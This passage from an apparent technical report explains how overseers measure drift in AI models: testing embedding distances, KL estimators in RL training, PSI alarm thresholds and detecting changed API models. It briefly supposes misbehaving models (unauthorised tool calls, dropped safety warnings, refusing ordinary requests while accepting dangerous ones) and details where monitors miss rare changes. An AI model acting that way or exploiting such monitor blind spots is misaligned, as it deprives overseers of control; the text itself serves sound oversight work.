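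Embeddings can be used to compare free-text outcomes, but they need testing first. One test takes sentences from the real application and writes two versions of each, a paraphrase in fresh words and a reversal of the meaning that keeps most of the wording. The reversal should be farther from the original than the paraphrase is. In Frias's audit, where distance was one minus cosine similarity, a reversed drug instruction was only 0.04 from the original, while one of the faithful rewrites was 0.13 away. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) applies a similar check to models that link sound to text. It divides the effect of reversing a description by the effect of swapping one sound for another, and gets 0.30 for one family of models and 0.12 for another model. An overseer who considers a reversal at least as serious as a change of topic would want a ratio of 1 or more.

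The test set should include changed digits, weakened obligations and dropped conditions as well as negations, and some of its examples should come from people who didn't build the system. Frias tried to repair the guard by accounting for shared wording. The revised guard's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on faithful and unfaithful rewrites, was 75% on one set of examples and 53% on a set written separately.

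If the embeddings fail, a stricter threshold is unlikely to help. Tosun and Ezerceli (2026) found this when grouping Turkish synonyms in *Beyond Cosine Similarity*, so they trained a classifier to separate synonyms, opposites and merely related words. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 90%. Other methods change the distances themselves. Counter-fitting uses word lists to push opposites apart, and *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) retrains embedding models on examples of negation and hedging. Cao gives more weight to the dimensions that respond to negation, but only for tasks where negation matters, because changing the embeddings everywhere could harm topic search. None of these methods has a track record as a cost function for oversight, so each would need the same test. MMD, which some auditors use to test served models, depends on its kernel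 in the same way.

Even a cost function that passes tests on pairs of sentences can fail once the distance averages over thousands of responses. The overseer should therefore reverse the meaning of 1% of the responses in a sample and compare the sample's score with that of an unchanged system. If the difference is too small to notice, counting reversals separately will work better than adjusting the costs.

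## Estimating a divergence from samples

There are too many possible responses to sum a divergence over all of them, so the KL on a training plot or in a drift report is an estimate from a sample. The choice of formula for that estimate is a second choice about what counts as deviation, after the choice of divergence. On a typical sample, two standard formulas for the same KL can differ by a factor of 200. Using a formula in training can also push the model away from the reference, even if the formula gives the correct KL on average.

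### Three estimators of reverse KL

The usual estimators need responses sampled from the new model and the probability that each model gives them. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, describes alternatives to the obvious formula that are less noisy, and researchers now call the three options k1, k2 and k3:

k1 = log(p/q)

k2 = ½ × [log(p/q)]²

k3 = log(p/q) + q/p − 1

The estimate is the average over the sample. For k1, this average approaches the reverse KL as the sample grows, so k1 is unbiased. It can be negative for a single response or a whole sample, although the KL itself never is. k2 is never negative, but it is biased because its average approaches a different divergence, which is close to KL only when the two models are close.

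k3 adds q/p − 1 to k1. Over the new model's responses, q/p averages Σ p × (q/p) = Σ q = 1, so the extra term averages zero and k3 is unbiased too. It is also never negative, because the logarithm of a number is never more than the number minus one.

The extra term tends to be low when the log ratio is high, which can cancel some of the noise. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, calculate how strongly the two move together. Their result implies that k3 is less noisy than k1 only if chi-squared with its arguments swapped, Σ q × (q/p) − 1, is less than twice the PSI. For small, evenly spread changes, this chi-squared is about equal to the PSI, and k3 is much less noisy. But for the safety warning that falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million, this chi-squared is about 100 and twice the PSI is only 0.18, so k3 is noisier than k1.

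### What a batch of 100 responses misses

Take the behaviour that rises from one in a million to one in a hundred, and suppose nothing else changes. Every response that shows it has a log ratio of 9.21, and every other response has −0.010. The true reverse KL is 0.082 nats. Here are the estimates from batches of 100 responses:

| Instances in the batch | Share of batches | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
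| 0 | 37% | −0.010 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.082 | 0.42 | 0.082 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 0.27 or more | 1.3 or more | 0.25 or more |

In more than a third of batches, k3 is close to zero, as if almost nothing had changed. The negative k1 is at least a hint that something is missing, because a KL cannot be negative, but with real responses, ordinary variation in the log ratios would usually hide that hint. k2 averages 0.42, five times the true value.

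If a behaviour appears in 1% of responses, a sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of containing no instance of it. The sample size needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance is about three divided by the behaviour's rate, so a behaviour that appears once in 10,000 responses requires about 30,000 responses.

k1 and k3 give very different estimates in the example of the lost safety warning. Almost no batch still contains a warning. In a batch without one, k1 gives 0.010, which is correct, while k3 gives 0.00005, which is 200 times too low. k3 is correct on average only because the one response in a million that still has the warning scores about 9,990. An overseer who plots only k3 will almost certainly miss the loss.

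Amini and colleagues may have run into this problem. They trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, then sampled 4,000 responses to each of 512 prompts. Single-response estimates averaged 6.76 nats for k1 (standard deviation 0.16) and 6.28 nats for k3 (standard deviation 2.54). They attribute k3's noise to negative reviews, which the original model often wrote and the new one rarely did, and its low average to numerical error. Responses missing from the sample could also explain the low average. The gap between k3 and k1 is the average of q/p minus one, so q/p averaged 0.52 in this sample instead of 1. We would expect this if about half of the original model's probability was on reviews that the new model almost never wrote.

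### Exact sums at each token

Amini and colleagues propose keeping the sampled text but calculating the exact KL at each token by summing over the whole vocabulary. This estimate is unbiased, never negative and never noisier than k1. In the film review test, it reduced the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11. It needs no extra runs of either model, since both already compute these probabilities, but storing them for every token takes a lot of memory.

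The exact sum can also detect a behaviour that the sample doesn't contain. If the first token determines whether a response shows the behaviour in the table, the KL at that token is 0.082 for every response, including those in the 37% of batches with no instance of the behaviour. But if the behaviour appears only after an unusual opening, and no sampled response has that opening, the exact sum won't detect it either.

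Exact sums also made training more reliable. Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with exact sums and 18 with k1, using a range of penalty coefficients. Of the models with the best trade-offs between reward and KL, 76% were trained with exact sums.

### The right value with the wrong gradient

Training follows a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model's weights changes the objective fastest. Changing the weights affects the average of an estimator k in two ways. It changes the value of k for each response, and it changes how often the model gives that response:

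gradient of the average = average of [gradient of k] + average of [k × gradient of log p]

A penalty in the reward subtracts β × k from the response's score, with k treated as a fixed number, so it produces only the second part. A penalty in the loss, which training minimises directly, produces only the first part, because the software differentiates k on the sampled responses without accounting for how they were chosen.

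For k1, the first part averages zero because probabilities always sum to one. k1 in the reward therefore has exactly the gradient of reverse KL, and k1 in the loss adds noise but no penalty. The next table shows what each combination minimises on average, if the samples come from the current model:

| Estimator | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | Reverse KL | Nothing |
| k2 | Neither KL | Reverse KL at each token |
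| k3 | Reverse KL minus forward KL at each token | Forward KL at each token |

GRPO usually includes the k3 estimator in the loss, so a team that believes it is penalising reverse KL may be following the gradient of forward KL instead.

k3 in the reward is worse. Near the reference, the two directions of KL are almost equal and cancel, which leaves hardly any penalty. Further away, the penalty can reward the model for losing a behaviour. In a one-token response, dropping the safety warning changes reverse KL minus forward KL by 0.010 − 0.082 = −0.072, which counts as an improvement. The reason is that k3 is positive for a response that has become rarer, so the penalty lowers that response's reward and makes it rarer still. k1 is negative for the same response, which raises its reward and helps to bring it back.

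### Training results

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested k1 and k3 in the reward and in the loss. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with four values of β. Using k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every value, and using k1 in the loss made some runs unstable. Training was stable with k3 in the loss, but k1 in the reward gave better results. At β = 0.05, the average relative advantage of k1 in the reward over k3 in the loss was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions for Qwen, and 16% and 4% for Llama.

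In an earlier experiment, k3 was also a weak penalty when used in the reward. Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with different penalties in the reward, then measured exact token-level KL on 28,000 tokens. KL grew faster with k3, or with no penalty, than with k1 or k2.

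Putting k1 in the reward isn't always safe, however. Yao and colleagues saw GRPO collapse when they subtracted the penalty before normalisation, which divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If every response in a group is correct, only the penalties differ, and the division cancels the penalty coefficient β, so a β of 0.001 has the same effect as a β of 1. In their main experiments, Shah and colleagues subtracted an average but did not divide by the standard deviation, which probably explains why k1 worked for them.

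Yao and colleagues avoid the problem by adding the penalty after normalisation, and they use k1 to estimate it. They argue that because k3 is never negative, it always counts against earlier tokens and can't distinguish helpful deviations from harmful ones. Their evidence is thin when the penalty is reverse KL. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the average share of problems solved in 16 attempts was 52.2% with k1 and 52.4% with k3. Subtracting a rough average from k3 should have made the signal more balanced, but it lowered the score to 47.9%.

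Stale samples cause another error. Training code often generates a large batch of responses and then updates the model several times, so later updates use responses from an older policy. If the older policy gave a token a probability of 0.1% and the current one gives it 1%, the token appears a tenth as often as it should, so its term needs a weight of 10. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* that GRPO's KL term omits this weight. Their corrected method beat DAPO by up to 6 percentage points on AIME 2024 and 2025, but they also changed the clipping and updated the reference during training, so the correction may account for only part of the gain.

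### Top-k KL with an averaged reference

In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) propose a top-k estimator that takes less computation than the exact sum. It calculates the KL terms exactly for the k most likely tokens and estimates the rest from one extra sampled token, with a correction that keeps the gradient unbiased. For reverse KL, the k tokens are the most likely ones under the current model. With k = 32, a token whose probability has risen from one in a million to one in a hundred would usually be among them, so its term of 0.092 would count whether or not the token was sampled.

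An exponential moving average (EMA) of the model's weights also replaces the fixed reference. Every ten steps, the new average is 99% of the old one plus 1% of the current weights, so the original model's share of the average halves about every 690 steps.

Zhang and Ba trained Qwen2.5-3B to answer questions with a search engine, and tested it on seven datasets:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
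| GRPO, k3 in the loss | 31.2% |
| The same with the averaged reference | 34.8% |
| Averaged reference, top-k reverse KL | 36.4% |
| Averaged reference, top-k reverse KL plus a push towards less likely tokens | 42.5% |
| Averaged reference, top-k forward KL | 42.3% |

The most informative comparison is between k3, which scored 34.8%, and top-k forward KL with the averaged reference, which scored 42.3%. Both follow the gradient of forward KL, but top-k is much less noisy. Removing bias mattered less. Top-k reverse KL has an unbiased gradient but scored 36.4%, and it caught up only when the researchers added a push towards less likely tokens. Leaving out the extra sampled token made the forward estimate slightly biased but barely changed the score (42.2%).

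On mathematics, the gain was smaller. A 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 52.8% over six benchmarks, compared with 50.3% for GRPO.

Zhang and Ba conclude that the penalty for reasoning models belongs in the loss, applied one token at a time, which contradicts Shah and colleagues. Part of their evidence is that WARP, an earlier method that penalises whole responses and also uses an averaged reference, scored only 10.6% on the search tasks. But WARP may differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker than one that changes only where the penalty is applied. Until someone runs that comparison on long tasks, a developer should try both k1 in the reward, without GRPO's division, and a top-k penalty in the loss.

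### Forward KL and JS in the reward

Forward KL and half of JS are averages over the reference's responses. Training samples come from the new model, so estimating these averages requires weighting each sample by q/p, which can be enormous. If a response's probability has fallen from 1 in 100 under the reference to 1 in a million under the new model, its k1 value is −9.2, but its forward KL term is 10,000 × log(10,000), or about 92,000. Its JS term is about 3,500, even though JS as a whole can't exceed 0.69.

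Wang and colleagues say this wide range of values made training unstable when they put forward KL or JS in the reward. PPO, the training algorithm, has to learn to predict future rewards, which was difficult when the penalty varied so much. A missing weight may also have caused the instability, since their printed formula for the penalty omits q/p. Without it, the forward KL term is −log(p/q), which averages to minus the reverse KL, so subtracting it would reward the model for moving away from the reference model. If their code follows the printed formula, the experiment is not a fair test of forward KL.

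Sun and colleagues had no such trouble with JS in the reward. It gave their highest win rate against an older OpenAI model, 49.8%, compared with 46.7% for k1 and 48.2% for no penalty. But their version also omits the weight and replaces negative values with zero, so it can't exceed 0.35 per token, or 0.007 after multiplying by their coefficient of 0.02. The result is therefore better evidence about the effect of a weak, bounded penalty than about JS.

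Replacing negative values with zero makes the estimate too high, even for k1, which is correct on average only because its negative values offset its positive ones. When a choice between two phrasings moves from 50/50 to 51/49, the true KL is 0.0002 nats, but k1 averages 0.010 if its negative values are set to zero.

### Checking the estimate

The best check is to calculate exact token-level KL on prompts kept out of training, and the responses must be fresh samples from the model under test. According to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, k3 on text from any other source estimates neither direction of KL. The set must also be large enough to include rare behaviours. At 200 tokens per response, the 28,000 tokens that Sun and colleagues used would be 140 responses, and a behaviour that appears in one response in a hundred would be absent from about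 a quarter of such sets. Prompts chosen to elicit the behaviours that matter make better use of the same number of tokens.

A developer can use the same measurement to check the gradient. They start from a model that has already moved away from the reference, set the reward to zero and train on the penalty alone. The exact KL should fall. If it rises or shows no clear trend, the estimator is probably in the wrong place.

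Logging k1, k2 and k3 together also takes almost no extra compute, since all three use the same probabilities. If k2 is far above k1, a few very large or very small ratios probably dominate. If k3 is well below k1, the new model may have stopped producing some of the reference's outputs, and the gap roughly estimates the total probability the reference gave them. For the lost warning, the gap is 0.010, exactly the warning's probability under the reference. This comparison works better on single tokens than on long responses, where q/p is usually close to zero and the gap is close to one regardless of what changed.

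Training logs should include the largest log ratio as well as the mean, because the rare behaviour has a lower mean than the harmless change of phrasing but a higher maximum. A batch of 100 responses has a 37% chance of missing the rare behaviour, but ten batches together have about a 0.004% chance, so the log should keep the maximum across batches, along with the text that produced it. Some of these texts will be harmless, such as those with a new spelling, and a person can usually rule them out by reading them.

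## Setting an alarm threshold for drift in behaviour categories

An overseer without access to a model's token probabilities can still count the model's behaviours. A classifier sorts responses into categories such as refusal, tool call or ordinary answer, or sorts requests by topic, and a monitor compares this week's shares with a baseline. The usual score for this comparison is the population stability index (PSI). Its standard cut-offs do not adjust for sample size, so they cause frequent false alarms in small samples and miss clear changes in large ones. A threshold calibrated for sample size fixes this, but it can still miss a rare behaviour that has become ten times as common.

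### The index and its cut-offs

If p is a category's share this week and q its share in the baseline, then

PSI = Σ (p − q) × log(p/q)

Multiplying this out gives Σ p log(p/q) + Σ q log(q/p), which is reverse KL plus forward KL. No category can contribute a negative amount, because p − q and log(p/q) always have the same sign. The total therefore splits into parts that show where a change came from. Here is an example from Ba, in which a banking chatbot receives 5,000 requests in each of two weeks:

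| Topic | Last week | This week | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account balance | 25% | 33% | 0.0222 |
| Blocking a card | 22% | 22% | 0 |
| Transfers | 20% | 18% | 0.0021 |
| Billing | 18% | 15% | 0.0055 |
| Other | 15% | 12% | 0.0067 |
| Total | | | 0.0365 |

Balance enquiries account for 61% of the total. The contributions don't show whether a category's share rose or fell, so that has to be read from the shares themselves.

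PSI comes from credit scoring, where lenders use it to check whether current applicants resemble the people a scoring model was built on. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace its name and the usual cut-offs of 0.10 and 0.25 to a 1994 work by Lewis. In Lewis's example, a value between the two calls for investigation, and a higher one may mean the model needs rebuilding. Yurdakul (2018) pointed out in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* that the cut-offs don't come from any calculation of error rates. They also vary between users. Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)* puts severe drift at 0.2, while Sudjianto and Burakov put significant change at 0.10.

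The cut-offs matter outside banking. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) reports that industrial tools for monitoring language models have converged on PSI for categorical data.

### What chance alone produces

Suppose the baseline has n items, this week's sample has m, and nothing has changed. A category's two sample shares will still differ a little. If its true share is s, the squared difference averages s(1 − s)(1/n + 1/m). For small differences, PSI is close to the sum of these squared differences, each divided by s. With r categories, the (1 − s) factors add up to r − 1, so chance alone produces an average PSI of about

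(r − 1) × (1/n + 1/m)

With ten categories and 100 items on each side, that is 0.18, already well above the 0.10 cut-off. With 1,000 items on each side, it is 0.018.

To set a threshold, an overseer needs the whole distribution of PSI when behaviour hasn't changed, not just its average. Yurdakul and Naranjo derived this distribution in 2020. If the two samples, of sizes n and m, are reasonably large, nm/(n + m) × PSI approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with r − 1 degrees of freedom, where r is the number of categories. This is the distribution of a sum of r − 1 squared standard normal variables, not the chi-squared divergence. Ba extends the result to other divergences, including KL and JS.

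For ten categories, a chi-squared variable with nine degrees of freedom exceeds 16.92 only 5% of the time. Dividing 16.92 by nm/(n + m) gives the PSI threshold. The last two columns show how often the usual cut-offs would raise an alarm if nothing had changed.

| Items on each side | 5% threshold for PSI | False alarms at 0.10 | False alarms at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.34 | 83% | 19% |
| 200 | 0.17 | 35% | 0.3% |
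| 400 | 0.085 | 1.8% | almost never |
| 1,000 | 0.034 | almost never | almost never |

The 0.10 rule gives a 5% false-alarm rate only with about 340 items on each side, and the 0.25 rule only with about 135. The chatbot's PSI of 0.0365 counts as "little change" under the usual bands, but with 5,000 requests on each side, the PSI scaled for sample size is 91, far above the threshold of 9.5 for five categories. Chance can't plausibly explain the shift, though a rise in balance enquiries may be harmless.

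With fixed categories, the part of PSI due to chance falls as the sample grows. Minitab's page, however, suggests that larger samples may need larger thresholds because PSI tends to rise with sample size.

The calibration also shows the value of a large baseline, which the overseer collects once and uses every week. With 1,000 items this week and ten categories, increasing the baseline from 1,000 items to 10,000 lowers the threshold from 0.034 to 0.019.

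Using m × PSI, the formula for a baseline known exactly, can undo the calibration when the baseline is itself a sample. Ba shows that with samples of equal size and five categories, this mistake raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 32%. With ten categories it would be 49%. The same problem applies to JS, for which Ba lists only the exact-baseline formula, 8m × JS. When the baseline is a sample, the multiplier is 8nm/(n + m).

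The second mistake is to divide PSI by its standard error and treat the result as a normal variable. Sudjianto and Burakov propose this test, but Ba points out that the normal approximation fails when nothing has changed. The square of their test statistic is then roughly nm/(n + m) × PSI, which follows the same chi-squared distribution as before. With ten categories, a one-sided 5% test would raise a false alarm about 97% of the time.

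The chi-squared distribution is only an approximation, and it becomes less accurate as counts shrink. Potgieter and colleagues simulated samples of 50 items from ten equally likely categories and compared each sample with an exactly known baseline. PSI reached 0.25 in 24% of samples when nothing had changed, whereas the chi-squared approximation gives 19%. A permutation test avoids this approximation.

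### How ordinary categories hide a rare one

Suppose a monitor sorts an agent's actions into ten categories, with 1,000 actions in the baseline and 1,000 this week. One category, unauthorised tool calls, rises from 0.1% to 1% of actions, and the other nine shrink slightly. The unauthorised calls contribute 0.009 × log 10 = 0.0207 to PSI, and the other nine categories together contribute less than 0.0001. The total is about 0.021, which is just above the 0.02 at which Sudjianto and Burakov's moderate band begins, but below every other usual cut-off and the calibrated threshold of 0.034.

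The threshold is that high because it has to allow for chance variation in all ten categories. In a real sample, some of that variation would add to the 0.021, so the alarm would still go off in roughly 40% of such weeks. But a monitor that compares unauthorised calls with everything else has only two categories, so its 5% threshold is 0.0077, and the same rise is far above that.

With only one call in the baseline and ten this week, the chi-squared approximation is unreliable and an exact test is safer. If nothing had changed, each of the eleven calls would be equally likely to fall in either week, and a split at least as uneven as ten to one would happen about 1% of the time, so this is decent evidence of a rise. Three calls in the baseline and eight this week would be weak evidence, since chance produces a split at least that uneven about 23% of the time.

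A rough formula gives the sample size for a single rare category. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from q to p with a 5% test, the monitor needs about

8 × (p + q) / (p − q)²

items on each side. For the rise from 0.1% to 1%, this is about 1,100. For a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% it is 24,000. The ten-category test needs about twice as many in each case. An overseer should therefore give each behaviour that matters its own category and its own alarm, and decide on these before looking at the data.

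Composite scores dilute rare changes further. *Agent Drift* (2026) uses a chi-squared statistic to compare how often an agent calls each tool in successive time windows. This statistic is one of 12 components in a stability index, and the tool-use components together make up a quarter of the index's weight. A team that uses such an index should also set alarms on its components.

Weighting the drift score can help if the weights reflect what matters. In *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026), experts weight each dimension of the traffic, so that a change in what users want counts for more than a change in how formally they write. The method also reports changes in individual categories. But weighting a whole dimension doesn't give a rare category within it any more influence relative to the other categories.

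### Empty categories

If a category has items in one sample and none in the other, PSI is infinite. Software usually avoids this with a workaround, and the workaround can matter more than the threshold. The PSI formula that Potgieter and colleagues give leaves out any category with no current items. Suppose refusals made up 5% of responses in the baseline:

| Refusals this week | Treatment | PSI |
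|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | None needed | 0.19 |
| 0 | Category left out | 0.003 |
| 0 | Zero replaced by half an item in 1,000 | 0.23 |
| 0 | Zero replaced by one in a million | 0.54 |

If a monitoring tool leaves out empty categories, a model that has stopped refusing altogether gets a far lower divergence score than one that still refuses occasionally. Users should test a tool with an empty category before relying on it.

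JS needs no workaround when refusals vanish. It gives 0.018 in that case and 0.016 when refusals fall to 0.1%, so it at least ranks the two changes correctly. When the two samples are the same size n, multiplying JS by 4n gives exactly the statistic for the G-test, a standard test that compares each sample with the two pooled together. Ba recommends the G-test as the first check for drift because its threshold doesn't depend on the choice of divergence. When the samples differ in size, the G-test weights each by its size.

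The drift monitor in *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* also uses JS, on the grounds that it reacts strongly to categories missing from one side. PSI reacts even more strongly, so the better reason to prefer JS is that it stays finite. The monitor divides JS by log 2 and takes the square root, which gives a score from 0 to 1. A score of 0.1 corresponds to a JS of about 0.007 nats, or a PSI of about 0.055 if the changes are small and evenly spread. A cut-off of 0.10 therefore means different things in the two systems. The monitor avoids fixed cut-offs by comparing each score with the scores that random permutations produce.

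### How finely to divide the categories

du Pisanie and Visagie (2020), in *On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards*, give an example in which ten categories start with 10% each and then alternate between 5% and 15%. PSI is 0.275, enough for the strongest warning under the usual rule. If the analyst merges neighbouring categories into five, each still has 20% and PSI is zero. In the same way, a single "refusal" category would hide a shift from polite refusals with an explanation to bare ones.

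Very fine categories cause the opposite problem, because their counts become too small to test. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, recommend at least five expected items per category in each sample, and preferably ten. Where that isn't possible, they suggest merging categories or using a permutation test. For a rare harmful behaviour, the permutation test is better because merging would hide the behaviour the overseer is looking for.

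The categories should stay fixed once monitoring starts, and so should the classifier that assigns them. If a team updates the classifier, it should run the new version on the baseline items too. Otherwise, the change in the classifier may set off the alarm even if the model hasn't changed.

### PSI, KL and JS compared

Karasan and Hekimoğlu compared the three measures in simulations with calibrated thresholds. They drew samples from two bell curves a quarter of a standard deviation apart, sorted the values into ten bins and counted how often each measure detected the difference at the 5% level. The first row of the table shows how often each measure gave a false alarm when the two curves were identical.

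| Test | PSI | Forward KL | JS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change, 200 items a side | 5.6% | 6.1% | 4.3% |
| Shift, 200 a side | 32% | 32% | 27% |
| Shift, 400 a side | 57% | 57% | 55% |
| Shift, 1,000 a side | 96% | 97% | 97% |

Sample size affects the detection rate far more than the choice of measure does. Increasing the sample from 200 to 1,000 items triples the detection rate, while the largest gap between measures is five percentage points. Part of that gap exists because the chi-squared threshold is slightly too strict for JS in small samples, as JS's lower false-alarm rate shows. Setting the thresholds with a permutation test would give every measure the same false-alarm rate and should narrow the gap.

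Small differences in these results mean little, because PSI's detection rate was slightly lower with 800 items a side than with 600, when a larger sample should have raised it. The shift was also smooth and affected common categories, where all f-divergences behave alike, so the comparison doesn't show which measure is best for rare categories.

Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend using the chi-squared thresholds only with at least 400 items on each side, and JS with fewer. This advice is reasonable for limiting false alarms, but in their simulation, testing with 400 items on each side missed a real shift more than 40% of the time. With ten categories, an overseer needs about 31/PSI items on each side for an 80% chance of detecting a shift, where PSI is the shift's true value. For a true PSI of 0.05, that is about 630 items on each side.

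### Many categories and many weeks

Setting a separate alarm for each category makes a false alarm more likely. If ten independent tests each have a 5% false-alarm rate, at least one will go off in about 40% of the weeks when nothing has changed. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a less strict alternative. It sorts the K tests by p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme, from smallest to largest. It then finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most (k/K) × 5%, and flags the k tests with the smallest p-values. If the tests are independent, the share of flags that are false averages at most 5% over many runs, counting a run with no flags as zero.

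In Ba's example, a dashboard tests 50 groups of prompts. Ten have p-values below 5%. The sixth smallest is 0.002, under its limit of 0.006, while the seventh is 0.008, over its limit of 0.007, so Benjamini–Hochberg flags six. Bonferroni sets a single limit of 0.001 and flags five. (Ba says it would flag only one, but five of the listed values are below 0.001.)

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure works well for a long list of topics that someone will review anyway. It works less well for a few dangerous behaviours, because the evidence needed to flag one depends on the results in all the other categories. An overseer can test those behaviours separately and give each its own false-alarm rate, with a higher rate where a miss would do more harm.

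False alarms also accumulate with repeated testing. One test a week at the 5% level has a 93% chance of producing at least one false alarm in a year, as Ba calculates. The overseer can choose the level based on how many false alarms the team can investigate. About one every two years corresponds to a weekly rate of 1%, which raises the ten-category threshold from 0.034 to 0.043 with 1,000 items in each sample.

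These figures assume that the weeks are independent, which is not quite true if every week uses the same baseline. An unusual baseline sample can set off the alarm week after week, though a larger baseline makes this less likely. For slow drift, Ba suggests methods such as the cumulative sum, which adds up small weekly excesses until the total crosses a threshold, but doesn't work out how to calibrate them for this purpose.

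### Allowing for changes too small to matter

With very large samples, a calibrated test detects changes too small to matter. Du Pisanie and Visagie simulated 100,000 items in ten equal categories, then moved one category from 10% to 9.5% and another to 10.5%. The calibrated PSI test raised an alarm almost every time.

They propose testing instead whether any category that matters has changed by more than a set proportion of its original share, called the tolerance. The score is the largest relative change among these categories, and the alarm threshold is the tolerance plus an allowance for chance. With a tolerance of 20% and ten equal categories, six of which matter, the threshold is 22% for 100,000 items and 43% for 1,000. Because the score is the largest change and not a sum, ordinary categories don't dilute a change in a rare one. The unauthorised tool calls in the earlier example would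 score 900%.

However, rare categories are noisy on this scale. If the expected number of unauthorised calls is one, the observed number will be three or more, a rise of at least 200%, about 8% of the time. An overseer who tracks both rare and common categories should therefore calibrate a threshold for each.

Potgieter and colleagues also allow a tolerance, but they still sum over categories. They set δ, the largest acceptable change in any category's share, in percentage points, and calculate the chi-squared divergence from the baseline. Two thresholds divide the results into green, amber and red. In their banking examples, the chance of a red result is at most about 5% if no category has moved by more than δ. If every category has moved by 2δ, the chance of amber or red is about 90%.

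This scheme has two drawbacks for an overseer. First, the thresholds are set for the worst case, in which all the categories move at once. With 20 equal categories, one moving alone would have to shift by more than four times δ to raise the score as much as all of them shifting by δ. Second, the recommended δ shrinks as the sample grows. With 20 categories, it is 0.15 percentage points for 10,000 items and 0.015 for a million, so with the larger sample the test would again flag trivial changes. An overseer who can tolerate a shift of one percentage point should set δ to that value directly.

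### Changes that leave the shares alone

A threshold on category shares cannot detect changes that cancel out. In the earlier example, the assistant began refusing ordinary requests and accepting dangerous ones, which left its overall share of refusals unchanged. Counting refusals separately for the two kinds of request would reveal the change, but someone would have to think of making that distinction.

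*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, suggests sending a fixed set of requests to both versions and counting how many get a different type of outcome, such as an answer, a refusal or a referral to a person. In the example, at least 300 dangerous requests and 300 ordinary ones would change outcome, which is 6% of the 10,000. The comparison identifies the requests that somebody should read, but it doesn't show whether a change is good or bad, and it misses changes in an answer's content when the type of outcome stays the same.

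Random sampling inflates this count. If a model refuses a borderline request half the time, two runs of the same version on that request will differ half the time. The overseer should therefore first run the old version twice on the same requests and use the number of differences as the baseline.

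## Detecting that a deployed language model has changed

Most people use a language model through an interface that its provider controls, so they can't directly check whether the model is still the one assessed last month. Providers change models to fix faults, cut costs or improve safety, and sometimes by accident. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went unnoticed for weeks.

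Tests that cost an outsider less than a dollar a year can detect such changes, even a single step of further training. But tests this sensitive also react to new hardware, and their scores don't indicate whether a change is harmful. A behavioural test is more relevant to harm, but it costs more and covers only the questions included in it. An auditor therefore needs to run a cheap test continuously, and a behavioural test at regular intervals and after each alarm.

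### Comparing samples of text

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares two samples of text using MMD. The auditor sends the same prompts to the interface and to a trusted reference, such as the published weights of an open model. To check whether an interface has changed over time, the auditor can use its earlier replies as the reference. The Hamming kernel counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token. "The cat sat down" and "The dog sat down" match at three of their four positions, so they score 3.

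With this kernel, the formula for MMD simplifies to

MMD² = Σ [p(token at this position) − q(token at this position)]²

summed over all tokens and positions, then averaged over prompts. The test therefore works even if no two replies are identical, as is usual for long texts. But squaring the differences makes it insensitive to rare behaviours. If only the first token changes, a shift between two phrasings from 50/50 to 90/10 scores 0.32. A behaviour that rises from one in a million to one in a hundred scores 0.0002.

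The kernel also ignores how tokens combine. Suppose a model answers "Yes, safe" half the time and "No, unsafe" the other half, and after an update it answers "Yes, unsafe" and "No, safe" equally often. Each word appears at each position as often as before, so MMD is zero, although the two versions never give the same answer.

To set the alarm threshold, the auditor can compute the MMD between many pairs of samples from the reference to see how large it gets by chance, or use a permutation test. Gao and colleagues tried the method on five Llama and Mistral models, using 25 prompts that asked the model to continue a Wikipedia passage. Some of the altered versions stored the weights at lower precision, which cuts costs, and others added a watermark to the text. With ten replies per prompt and a 5% false-alarm rate, the median detection rate was 77.4%, but the test detected a switch from 32-bit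 to 16-bit weights much less often. It also detected fine-tuning on code more than half the time after 42 training steps, although the prompts were unrelated to code.

In summer 2024, the researchers tested 31 endpoints (each a particular model served by a particular company) at nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven failed, meaning their text differed from that of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit weights. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. One was as far from the true Llama model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, and the samples suggest its text was less varied than it should have been. A different sampling setting could cause that without any change of model. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and its endpoints passed every test. The researchers disclosed the connection and published their code and data.

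### Tracking log probabilities

Some interfaces also return the log probabilities, or logprobs, of the most likely next tokens. These contain much more information than the single token the model samples. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses them in a very cheap test.

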